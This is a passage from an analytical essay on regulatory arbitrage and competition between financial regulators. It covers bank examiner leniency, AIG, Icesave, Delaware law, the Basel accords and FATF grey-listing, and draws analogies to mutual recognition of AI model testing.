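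American law provides a way around this. State-chartered banks answer to both their state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To spare banks duplicate inspections, Congress passed a law in 1994 that led state and federal examiners to take turns. One examines the bank, and the other follows 12 or 18 months later, depending mainly on the bank's size. Both use the same CAMELS scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

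State and federal examiners take turns examining a bank on a fixed schedule, regardless of its health. Suppose the bank's true condition deserves a score of c, a state examiner adds s to it and a federal examiner adds f. The condition changes over time, but there is no reason to expect it to be worse whenever the federal examiner arrives. Over many rotations, federal scores therefore differ from state scores by an average of f − s, the effect of the supervisor alone. Because each bank is compared with itself, differences in risk between banks don't affect the result.

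Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to examinations from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. The gap was widest for banks under the Federal Reserve, which issued 73% of their downgrades. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. Federal and state examiners differed most on the management score, where they have the most room for judgement.

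The banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios in the periods after a federal examination. Some began adjusting their accounts shortly before the federal examiners were due, so the study probably understates how much tougher those examiners were.

The banks couldn't choose which examiner came next, so this isn't arbitrage in itself, but it shows what a bank could gain by choosing. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its examiners were. Lenient states tended to have fewer resources for supervision, or high unemployment that made officials reluctant to be strict with local lenders. The researchers found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by the banks.

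States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a wider gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted later trouble at that bank. This suggests that state examiners missed or excused real problems. However, the rotation of examiners isolates their effect on ratings but not on failures. State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak, and a weak economy also makes banks fail.

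The sample is also limited. Only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, and Federal Reserve members also had to have less than $10 billion in assets. The results may therefore not apply to very large banks or to banks already in serious trouble. Other researchers have nevertheless used the basic finding in their own work. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) takes the leniency of state examiners as given and uses the rotation to study strict supervision in the 2008 crisis.

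A foreign government that compared the state and federal rating systems on paper would have found them identical and declared them equivalent. To see the difference, it would have needed to look at how examiners used them. A government deciding whether to recognize another country's AI evaluations would likewise need to look at how the testing institutes work in practice, even if they share a manual.

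### Whether the riskier business moved

The British and international studies don't show whether arbitrage sends the most dangerous business to the weakest supervisor, which is the usual worry. Houston and colleagues measured how much banks' foreign claims grew but not how many of the loans went bad. Aiyar and colleagues did not compare later losses on the branch loans with those on the loans they replaced, so the branches may have lent to sound borrowers.

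Moving a sound loan to a bank with less capital can weaken the banking system. On £100 million of ordinary business loans, a bank at the average British minimum needed £10.8 million of capital, while a branch of a bank with an 8% requirement needed £8 million. If the loans moved from the first bank to the second, they had £2.8 million less capital behind them, even though they were no riskier than before.

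Other research on the question is divided. Temesvary (2023) cites several earlier studies in support of the view that international banks take on more risk when they can exploit regulatory gaps. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 takeovers of foreign banks and found that the buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the banks they bought. It concluded that not all forms of regulatory arbitrage may be a cause for concern. Its evidence includes share price reactions to the deals, which are a poor guide to public safety because shareholders can gain from a risk that depositors or taxpayers would pay for. Even so, a buyer used to stricter rules might improve a badly run bank.

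### AIG and its savings-bank supervisor

The American insurer AIG had $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007 and operated in 130 countries. The OTS, which had just become Countrywide's regulator, supervised the whole group. According to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), the testimony of an OTS regional director, the agency chartered a savings bank for AIG in 1999, and AIG's ownership of that bank brought the parent company under OTS supervision. The bank had $1.1 billion in assets when Finn testified, about a thousandth of the group's total at the end of 2007.

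European supervisors had to decide whether this was good enough. The EU's Financial Conglomerates Directive (2002/87/EC) covered groups that combined insurance with banking or securities business. If the parent company was outside the EU, Article 18 required European authorities to verify that a regulator in its home country supervised the whole group in an equivalent way. When the directive was new, the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of American financial experts, had suggested that the EU might accept a supervisor less intrusive than the Federal Reserve. The committee wasn't worried about laxity because it thought group supervision was unnecessary.

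In AIG's case, the French banking regulator, the Commission Bancaire, made the decision. It found the OTS equivalent, according to testimony by the OTS's acting director, Scott Polakoff, quoted in the blog post *Office of Thrift Supervision on AIG* (2009). Finn says the OTS learned of this in January 2007.

A wider European review came to the same view a year later. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *IWCFC and CEBS advice to the EU Commission* (February 2008) found the OTS and four other American authorities equivalent, with limited caveats. Its main source was a questionnaire that the American authorities had filled in themselves. The reviewers also asked European supervisors about their dealings with the Americans, and were told that cooperation was good. They concentrated on what had changed since an earlier review in 2004.

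The OTS downgraded AIG the following month. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the company $85 billion, and the American government took an 80% stake. AIG's trouble came largely from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a loan or bond defaults. By December 2005 the subsidiary had about $80 billion of these obligations, many of them tied to risky American mortgages. When mortgage investments lost value, the subsidiary's customers demanded collateral. AIG had also lent out its insurers' securities for cash and put much of the cash into mortgage bonds. When the borrowers wanted their money back, AIG couldn't sell the bonds for enough to repay them.

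Finn argued that American law directed the OTS to protect the savings bank, not the wider group or the financial system, and that European recognition gave it no extra powers. He was defending his agency, but his argument is a serious criticism of the equivalence decision. One of the reviewers' aims was to prevent a disorderly failure caused by poor controls at group level, yet the agency they accepted to supervise a trillion-dollar group had legal duties centred on one very small part of it.

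The OTS could still have done more with the powers it had. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, quotes Polakoff as admitting that the agency should have taken an entirely different approach in 2004. Dudley (2009), then president of the New York Fed, called the lack of effective group-wide supervision a critical factor in the disaster.

AIG is a clearer case of misplaced reliance than of arbitrage. It in effect acquired a supervisor by opening a savings bank, but Financial Products was in business well before that, and there is no good evidence that AIG wanted the OTS because it was weak. A French refusal might not have prevented the crisis. Financial Products had stopped selling the swaps more than a year before the French decision, so by then tougher supervisors could at most have made AIG hold more cash against them.

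### Icesave

Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, launched Icesave, an online savings account with high interest rates, in the UK in October 2006 and in the Netherlands in May 2008. It took the deposits through branches. The European Economic Area (EEA) extends most of the EU's single-market law to some countries outside the EU, including Iceland. Under Directive 2006/48/EC, a bank licensed in one EEA country could open branches in all the others, and its home regulator stayed responsible for its solvency. The host country had a say mainly over the branch's liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals.

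Britain and the Netherlands had therefore accepted Icelandic supervision in advance, by treaty, along with that of every other EEA country, without ever judging its quality. They had accepted Iceland's deposit insurance too. Directive 94/19/EC made the home country's scheme responsible for the first €20,000 of each branch customer's savings, and British and Dutch insurance only topped this up.

Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, ran its British savings accounts through a subsidiary, which was a British bank supervised by the FSA. Landsbanki's branch gave it more freedom to send deposits home to fund the rest of its business. This freedom was probably part of the branch's appeal. If so, Icesave was an example of arbitrage through legal form, though a branch was also the normal way for a European bank to expand. During 2008 the FSA pressed Landsbanki to move the accounts into a subsidiary,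 but the bank failed first.

Iceland's financial regulator took control of Landsbanki on 7 October 2008. Around 300,000 British savers, roughly as many people as lived in Iceland, had about £4.5 billion in its Icesave accounts. Dutch savers had another €1.7 billion. The British government froze Landsbanki's assets the next day, using powers in an anti-terrorism law. Kaupthing's British subsidiary failed the same week, but British authorities could use British law to transfer its savings accounts to another bank.

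Iceland's deposit insurance fund had far too little money to repay the savers. The British and Dutch governments paid them and asked Iceland for reimbursement, but Icelandic voters rejected the proposed terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which rules on EEA law for Iceland, decided that the directive had not obliged the Icelandic state to pay when its insurance scheme could not repay depositors after the whole banking system collapsed. Landsbanki's estate finished repaying the priority claims in January 2016. Better supervision might have kept Icesave smaller, but the host countries had also relied on a guarantee that a country of Iceland's size could not honour if its largest banks failed together.

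## When competition between regulators lowers standards

A host country can lose money through weak foreign supervision, as Britain and the Netherlands did with Icesave, without any race downward. The argument that competition will make authorities lower their standards has four premises:

1. Firms can move from one authority to another.
2. Authorities gain from hosting them.
3. Part of the harm from weak standards falls abroad.
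4. Outsiders find it hard to tell that standards are poor.

### Movable firms and willing hosts

An American company can change which state's law governs it at very little cost by merging into a subsidiary in the new state, without relocating its offices or staff. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, cites a count of 607 such moves between 1995 and 2013.

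Many firms still don't move when rules tighten. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, points out that businesses haven't fled to "pollution havens" in large numbers, nor has capital fled higher company taxes. Bradford distinguishes rules on capital, which can leave a country, from rules on what consumers may buy. A firm can't escape consumer rules by moving, because its customers stay where they are. Rules on banks fall somewhere in between. When Britain raised capital requirements, foreign branches seem to have replaced only about a third of the lost lending.

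Recognition makes this premise stronger, because a firm that needs only one approval may be able to choose who grants it.

Some authorities gain from hosting firms. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it made money when Countrywide switched to it. But many governments pass up firms they could profit from. Kahan and a colleague, Ehud Kamar, argued in 2001 and 2002 that Delaware was the only American state making a serious effort to attract company registrations. Most other states charged either a low flat fee or a tax that companies paid wherever they were registered, so extra registrations would have brought in little money. Competing seriously would also have been politically difficult. In most states, creating a specialist business court like Delaware's would have required a constitutional amendment.

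This is a good reason to doubt that every authority will join a race. But a single authority that did could do a lot of damage if mutual recognition made its approvals valid everywhere.

### Harm abroad and hidden quality

The other two premises are closely connected, and Sinn (2001), in *Risk Taking, Limited Liability and the Competition of Bank Regulators*, modelled how they work together in banking. The model starts from the fact that a bank's owners can't lose more than the capital they have put in. Suppose the bank has promised to repay its lenders R, its capital is worth C, and its loans fail with probability f. If the loans fail, the lenders get only C. On average, the owners therefore avoid paying:

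f × (R − C)

If R is 100, C is 10 and the chance of failure is 5%, this is worth 4.5 to the owners. If they switch to loans with a 10% chance of failure, it is worth 9. They can also increase its value by holding less capital.

Lenders who could see all this would charge risky banks more, and the advantage would disappear. Sinn assumes that they can't tell one bank from another and so charge every bank the same rate. Governments respond by setting minimum capital requirements, which protect lenders but reduce the profit of any bank that can't persuade lenders it has become safer. In the model, a government chooses the requirement that maximises:

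α × lenders' gain + β × bank profits

In Sinn's model, the government picks the efficient requirement if the share of the banks' lenders who live in the country equals the share of the banks that its residents own. If a larger share of the lenders than of the owners is foreign, the government gives too little weight to the lenders and sets the requirement too low. This problem was growing when Sinn wrote, as the foreign share of German banks' lenders had doubled between 1980 and 1996.

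The best reply to the third premise is that foreigners can charge for the harm they expect. If lenders understood each country's banking law, banks in strict countries could borrow more cheaply, and the savings would cover the cost of strict rules even if every lender were foreign. Sinn accepts the logic but doubts that savers could keep track of roughly 200 banking laws. His more general argument, which he calls the Selection Principle, is that governments tend to regulate where markets have already failed, so competition between governments is likely to fail for the same reason.

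The third premise depends on the fourth when the victims are a firm's customers, but not when they had no dealings with the firm. A company hacked with the help of a badly tested AI model may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case it had no chance to demand a lower price or refuse the deal.

As for the fourth premise, professional investors are better informed than ordinary savers. Kahan thinks stock markets are unlikely to misprice a law that greatly affects what companies are worth. But the quality of supervision is much harder to observe than a law, which is published. Researchers needed fifteen years of ratings to measure how much more lenient American state bank examiners were than federal ones.

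### Two countries that test AI models

In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B both test AI models, and the testing business is worth 8 in total to whoever hosts it. A strict tester lets nothing harmful through, while a lax one lets through harm of 3 in every market that accepts its approvals.

Without recognition, a developer needs approval in each country where it sells, so each country keeps business worth 4 whether its testing is strict or lax. Lax testing gives a country 4 − 3 = 1 and strict testing gives it 4, so it tests strictly whatever the other country does.

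If the countries recognise each other's approvals, developers need only one, and they all prefer the easier test. If A alone is lax, it gets all the business and suffers the harm at home, which leaves it with 8 − 3 = 5. B gets no business but still suffers the harm from models that A approved, so it ends up with −3. If both are lax, they split the business and end up with 1 each.

| With recognition (A's result, then B's) | B strict | B lax |
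|---|---|---|
| A strict | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| A lax | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 from lax testing and 4 from strict testing. If B is lax, A gets 1 from lax testing and −3 from strict testing. Lax testing is therefore better for A in both cases, as it is for B. Both end up with 1, down from 4 before recognition. Only recognition has changed, and neither government has become more careless or corrupt.

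A is lax because the extra business (4) is worth more to it than the harm (3), even though its residents suffer as much as B's. If the harm were 5, a lone lax tester would get 3, and neither country would want to go first. But if B became lax anyway, A would get −1 by joining it and −5 by staying strict. Strict testing would then last only as long as each country trusted the other to stay strict.

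The incentive to relax testing also depends on how much business moves. With harm back at 3, suppose that only a share m of the strict country's business moves. A lone lax tester then gets 4 + 4m − 3, which is more than 4 only if m is above three quarters. The example also assumes that B keeps accepting A's approvals whatever happens, but a real host could stop.

### When regulators gain from acting together

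*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) analyses a similar problem in banking, where regulators choose a degree of strictness rather than just strict or lax rules. *Governance and Policy Challenges* (Dell'Ariccia, 2016) explains the model in plain terms. In the model, banks compete across borders, but each country regulates its own. Each regulator wants a stable banking system and profitable banks. Stricter rules make the banks safer but less profitable.

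Stricter bank rules in country A help country B in two ways. B's banks become safer because the banks they deal with are safer, and they win business from A's banks, which now have higher costs. A's regulator ignores the first benefit because it goes to foreigners, and the second is a loss for its own banks. Both push it towards weaker rules.

The outcome is bad for both countries. Acting alone, A tightens its rules until a little more strictness would bring it no further gain. Tightening them slightly more would leave A almost no worse off and would still help B. If both countries do this, each loses almost nothing from its own change and benefits from the other's. Standards are therefore lower than either country would want if it could count on the other to act too. They can still be far above zero, so "race to the bottom" is a slightly misleading name.

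The solution in the model is a single regulator that sets one standard for every country, but that standard may suit some countries badly because their banking systems have different needs. A single regulator is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when countries' banks do a lot of business with one another and the countries need similar rules. Dell'Ariccia thinks the eurozone's banking union fits this description.

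The model also predicts that all the countries will prefer a common standard only if it is higher than the strictest country's existing one. Suppose A has chosen 10 on some scale of strictness, B has chosen 6, and somebody proposes 8 as a compromise. B would have to be stricter than it thinks best, while A's banks would become less safe to deal with and more competitive. Both changes would hurt B, so it would refuse. With a common standard above 10, A would have to tighten its rules too, which would at least give B something in return for tightening its own.

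The model helps answer the fear that international agreements settle on the lowest common denominator. In it, even lax B would reject a common standard of 6, because B would lose from it. Real governments might still agree to such a standard for reasons the model leaves out, such as sparing their firms the cost of duplicate tests.

In the model, cooperation is harder with more than two countries. If A and B form a union and tighten their rules, their banks lose business to banks in C, so A and B have less reason to form the union. C also has less reason to join, because it already benefits from the safer banks in A and B. A small group of strict countries therefore won't necessarily grow into a large one.

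A central authority that relies on local inspectors can also weaken their incentive to investigate. Dell'Ariccia describes later work with Elena Carletti and Robert Marquez in which local supervisors gather the information and a tougher central supervisor decides what to do with it. If the two disagree strongly enough, the local supervisor may prefer not to look very hard, because anything it finds could lead to an intervention it doesn't want. Banks can then take more risk than they would if each country supervised them independently.

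### How strict markets can raise standards elsewhere

Some competition pushes standards up. Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* challenged the claim that free trade weakens environmental and consumer protection, as Vogel and Kagan describe in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. California has strict environmental rules and a market too large for most manufacturers to give up. A carmaker that has to meet those rules may find it cheaper to build every car that way than to run two production lines. Vogel called this the "California effect".

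A similar effect may exist for workers' rights. Greenhill and co-authors found that a country's respect for collective labour rights depended on the labour rights of the countries it traded with, rather than on how much it traded overall. This is hard to reconcile with a general race downward, in which labour rights would worsen wherever trade grew.

Bradford applied the idea to the EU and called it the "Brussels effect". The effect requires a large market and a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and firms must find it impractical to keep different standards for different markets. Under these conditions, companies adopt the EU's rule worldwide even if no other government does. They may then lobby their own governments to copy it, so that domestic rivals have to bear the same costs.

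Bradford's conditions explain much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, who tend to have different industries in mind. Consumer products meet the conditions well, but finance meets them badly because capital is mobile and a bank can easily book different loans in different places.

Both effects also depend on the strict market enforcing its own standard. If California agreed to admit any car that another state had approved, carmakers could design for the laxest state and would no longer have a reason to meet California's rules anywhere. Unconditional recognition removes the pressure that raises standards. Conditional recognition can keep some of that pressure, as the EU's margin condition for American clearing houses did.

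### The argument over Delaware

American company law is the classic case in the debate about regulatory competition. The state where a company is registered sets the law governing relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. Most large listed companies choose Delaware. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, reports that registration taxes supplied on average 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. This revenue gives the state a strong reason to please whoever decides where a company registers.

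In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that Delaware had written law that favoured managers over shareholders because managers choose where a company incorporates. He called the result a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company under bad law. The company would find it more expensive to raise money, and its low share price might attract a takeover in which the managers lost their jobs. Managers would therefore want good law, and states would compete to provide it.

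Researchers have tested these claims with event studies, which compare a share's price around an announcement with the price expected without it. Romano counts eight event studies of companies that moved to another state. Share prices rose in all eight, by an average of 1.28%, though not every result was statistically significant. Romano takes this as support for Winter. Kahan objects that shareholders must approve a move, so even managers who would like worse law can propose only moves that shareholders will accept. The studies also leave out companies whose managers prefer to stay under a bad law.

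Other studies compared companies in different states. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, by about 5% according to Romano. But Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found the advantage only among small companies between 1991 and 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002. This evidence doesn't support a strong version of either theory.

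Nevada is a better example of a state using lax law to compete for companies. In 2003 it raised its maximum registration tax from $85 to $11,100, and it has attracted some companies that want very little legal supervision of their managers. About 6% to 7% of companies that register outside their home state register in Nevada. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar, 2017) found no convincing evidence that registering there lowers share prices. So far this looks more like companies choosing between different kinds of corporate law than a general collapse of standards.

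Delaware's recent change to its corporate law is more worrying. Its courts used to review a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder very strictly unless two groups had approved it: a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders. In 2025 a law, SB 21, made either approval enough to avoid that review for most deals. The law firm Foley & Lardner treats SB 21 as the state's response to companies leaving.

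*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies registered elsewhere. After SB 21 was announced, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse, a loss of about $700 billion. Shares of Delaware companies that give insiders extra votes did 2.3% worse than those of other Delaware companies, as one would expect if investors feared that insiders would take advantage of the new law.

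*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), a simpler comparison, leaves open whether SB 21 harms shareholders. Khoo and Tallarita's result deserves more weight because they controlled for company size, profitability and debt, and the simpler study did not. Even so, no event study can completely rule out that other news on the same days hurt Delaware companies more than others.

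If Khoo and Tallarita are right, both sides of the old argument have a point. Investors marked down the shares because of the weaker law, as Winter would have predicted, but Delaware had relaxed its law anyway while companies were leaving. The change doesn't seem to have stopped the departures. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts another twelve large public companies that left in the first half of 2026, most of them for Texas.

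Even clear evidence about Delaware company law wouldn't show whether competition between regulators lowers safety standards. Romano argues that company law doesn't significantly affect outsiders, because managers and shareholders bear its costs and benefits. Shareholders can also sell their shares or vote against moving the company to another state. People in another country who are harmed by a dangerous product can do neither, so the market pressure that Winter relied on would be much weaker.

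### The 1988 Basel accord

Bank regulators have tried to stop a race to lower standards by agreeing on a minimum. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from twelve rich countries, published a minimum standard for bank capital. The committee wanted to make international banking safer and to reduce unfair competition between banks from different countries. American banks had complained that holding less capital let Japanese rivals undercut them.

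By the end of 1992, an international bank had to satisfy this rule:

capital ≥ 8% × (assets weighted by risk)

At least half of the capital had to be core capital, mainly money from shareholders and past profits. Ordinary business loans had a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to the governments of most rich countries zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of business loans and $4 million for the same amount of mortgages. The accord had no legal force, so each country had to write it into its own rules.

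The 1988 Basel Accord was fairly successful on its own terms. A Basel Committee working group later reported that the average capital ratio of major banks in the member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Almost every country with international banks eventually adopted the standard, including many that had not helped write it. Adoption was wider than Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model would suggest. Banks from outside the group probably wanted the standard because foreign regulators and lenders trusted it, much as exporters want to meet California's rules.

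Sinn goes further and treats the Basel accords as a reaction to the failure of competition between national regulators. If competition had worked, he argues, countries could have tried different rules and learned which were best. But governments also wanted to protect their own banks from rivals with lower costs, so the accords don't prove that standards had been falling.

The accord left banks plenty of room for arbitrage. A loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, which encouraged banks to keep the riskier loan because it paid more. A promise to lend needed no capital if it lasted a year or less, so banks offered promises that lasted 364 days. The accord also set only a minimum, so it didn't close the gap between British banks and foreign branches in London.

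A more serious weakness was that the accord harmonised the capital ratio but left supervision to each country. In a model by Florian Buck and a co-author, regulators protect the public with both capital requirements and supervision, and a race to the bottom follows if other countries can't observe how much effort a regulator puts into supervision. A common capital rule helps, but a government can still favour its banks by examining them less carefully. Sinn reports that several Asian countries had lenient banking rules or ignored them in practice before the crisis of 1997. South Korean banks' capital fell from 9.5% of their assets (not adjusted for risk) in 1990 to 6.5% in 1996. Landsbanki reported a capital ratio comfortably above 8% a few months before it failed.

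## How countries grade one another's supervision

Through peer assessment, countries try to find out how well each of them supervises its banks, which they can't learn from a common capital rule like the 1988 Basel accord. Officials from several countries review another country's rules or supervision against a standard that all of them have accepted, then report their findings, often with grades.

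Peer assessors examine a government and its agencies against a shared standard, not a host country's own rules. Unlike inspectors, who work for an authority that can punish the firms it examines, they can't order anybody to do anything. Their work also differs from an audit, in which an accountant checks one organisation's books, usually for a fee that the organisation pays. Peer assessors leave decisions about equivalence and access to the host country, which may read their report before it decides.

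### Having a rule and having one that works

Suppose an international standard requires countries to make banks, casinos and estate agents report suspicious payments. A reviewer can ask whether a country has such a law, whether the law covers everyone it should, and whether the police act on the reports. A country could pass one of these tests and fail another. Its law might leave out estate agents, or it might copy the standard word for word while the police leave the reports unread.

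Judging whether a law works is by far the hardest part of a review. Reviewers can read a statute at their desks, but to judge its effects they need case files, statistics and frank conversations with the people who apply it. Some peer assessments therefore only compare the rules with the standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, also assesses results. It gives one set of ratings for "technical compliance", meaning a country's laws and institutions, and another for "effectiveness", meaning the results they produce.

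### A FATF evaluation from start to finish

The procedures in FATF (2022) start with a team of five or six assessors, mostly officials from member countries. The team must include at least one legal, one financial and one law-enforcement expert. All assessors must complete a training course and disclose conflicts of interest. FATF's permanent staff support the team and draft the analysis of the country's laws.

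Seven months before the assessors visit, the country sends them details of its new laws and an account of the risks it faces. FATF also asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them, which gives the assessors some evidence that the country doesn't control. The team then decides which areas to examine most closely and reviews the text of the laws. It counts only laws in force by the end of its visit.

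The visit usually lasts 13 to 16 working days, with nine or ten days of meetings. Assessors can meet banks and other private firms without government officials present if they think officials would stop people from talking freely. Before leaving, they settle on preliminary ratings and give the government a written summary of their main findings.

Assessors give a country a technical rating of compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of FATF's 40 recommendations. They also rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 desired outcomes.

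At least 27 weeks then pass before FATF's members discuss the report. The country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors in person to argue over any remaining disagreements. Three reviewers, generally two from FATF's side and one from another assessment body, check whether the evidence supports the ratings and whether FATF has treated similar countries alike. The reviewers must come from countries other than the assessors' own. They can't change the report, but the assessors have to explain to the members what they did with the reviewers' comments. The process takes about 14 months from the country's first submission to the final discussion.

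FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, spends three or four hours on a typical report and can direct changes only by consensus, not by a vote. A country that dislikes a rating therefore can't get it changed with the support of only a few other members.

The ratings determine what happens next. FATF puts every country into regular follow-up, the lightest form of monitoring, unless its ratings meet at least one of these conditions:

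| | Enhanced follow-up | Referral for possible grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| All technical ratings | One non-compliant, or five partially compliant | 15 partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Six core recommendations | One partially compliant | Three partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Effectiveness | One low, or six moderate | Six low, or nine low or moderate including two low |

A country that scores "low" on six outcomes faces referral even if its laws are perfect, so it can't avoid referral just by copying the standard into law.

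A referred country normally has 12 months to deal with its most important faults. If it hasn't largely dealt with them by then, FATF draws up a revised plan, asks for a high-level political commitment and publicly names the country as under increased monitoring, which is known as the "grey list". To come off the list, the country must complete the plan and then host another team, which usually spends two days checking that the reforms are in place and likely to last. Countries that don't cooperate or don't make enough progress can end up on the "black list", for which FATF asks other governments to take protective measures.

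The grey list changes often. On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from it and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker report in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026) that Vietnam stayed on the grey list and that FATF warned it about slow reform.

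### What grey-listing costs

Grey-listing can be expensive for a country, even though it doesn't forbid anyone to do business there. Foreign banks may decide that customers in that country are no longer worth the extra checks.

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure how grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) affects a country's capital flows. They collected quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data cut the main sample to 81 countries, of which FATF had grey-listed 28.

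The difficulty is that countries with weak money-laundering controls often have other problems that put investors off. A country's credit rating might fall in the same year that FATF lists it, and the listing would then get the blame for money that left because of the rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, exchange rates, growth forecasts and combinations of these. An ordinary regression can't handle so many, so they used a machine-learning method called lasso, which chooses the coefficients that minimise:

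average squared error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes)

The second term penalizes complexity. It pushes a variable's coefficient to zero if the variable adds little to the prediction, and a larger λ removes more variables. But lasso picks variables because they predict well, so it might drop one needed to separate the effect of listing from everything else. Kida and Paetzold therefore ran it twice, once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and once to find those that predict grey-listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression along with the listing itself.

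They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6%. They measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows per quarter. During the 2008 financial crisis, only about one in four of the countries had a larger quarterly fall.

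This estimate probably overstates the effect of the announcement itself, because it covers a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, when other things can also go wrong in a country. With a window of one quarter on each side, the fall was 4.8%. Listings also made up only 0.7% of the observations. Kida and Paetzold tried to compensate by adding artificial listings similar to the real ones and removing some of the other observations, and found falls of 6.3% to 7.5%. These results are reassuring about the statistics, but they add no new information about what happens to listed countries.

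Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a later working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank. They estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, which would be $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the $100 billion economy. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Another cause would be unlikely to coincide so regularly with FATF's publication dates.

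The two studies' estimates are less contradictory than they look. Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately left out what banks and investors did while the evaluation was under way, and Kida and Paetzold noticed money leaving countries a few quarters before FATF listed them. The full cost of a bad evaluation may therefore lie between the two estimates. Some of that cost also lasts after FATF takes a country off the list. Only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back, perhaps because banks are slow to restore ties they have cut with foreign banks.

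Neither study shows that grey-listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say explicitly that their results concern market discipline, not the amount of money laundering. Some of the missing money may have moved into informal channels, although Kida and Paetzold found too little evidence of this to explain most of the fall.

### How the Basel Committee graded the EU

The Basel Committee has run its own peer assessments since 2012, under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. Assessors compare a member's rules for international banks with Basel III, the 2010 successor to the earlier accords. They grade each main part of the rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and then give an overall grade.

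In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall. It found eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules compliant and four largely compliant (*Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, 2014). The overall grade isn't an average, and a country can receive a "materially non-compliant" grade for failing to meet key provisions of the standard.

One of the two failing parts concerned banks that use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The Committee graded this part materially non-compliant, objecting mainly to how the EU treated loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments.

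The other part got the lowest grade. A bank's derivatives lose value when the trading partner on the other side becomes less creditworthy, and Basel III requires the bank to hold capital against this risk. The EU had exempted certain derivatives from this requirement, largely to keep hedging cheap for non-financial companies.

On the same day, the Committee found American rules "largely compliant", a grade for minor departures with a limited effect on financial stability or fair competition, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*. It had found every other jurisdiction reviewed by then compliant. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, pointed out that the EU often claimed to lead the world on financial standards. The EU was also home to 14 of the 30 banks that regulators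 considered most important to the global system, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014).

The EU did not fully comply. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reports that Fitch, a credit-rating agency, thought fixing all the major faults would mean changing the EU's main regulation on bank capital. The EU has since revised that regulation twice, in 2019 and 2024, and adopted many newer Basel standards. But it kept an exemption for derivatives both times, and in 2019 it made its capital discount for loans to small businesses more generous.

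The grade didn't show that European banks were unsafe, because the programme doesn't examine whether banks hold enough capital. It also doesn't examine how supervisors do their jobs, so a country could earn the top grade with exemplary rules and examiners who never inspect a bank's books. This kind of review would have missed the leniency of American state bank examiners.

### Reviews by the IMF and the Financial Stability Board

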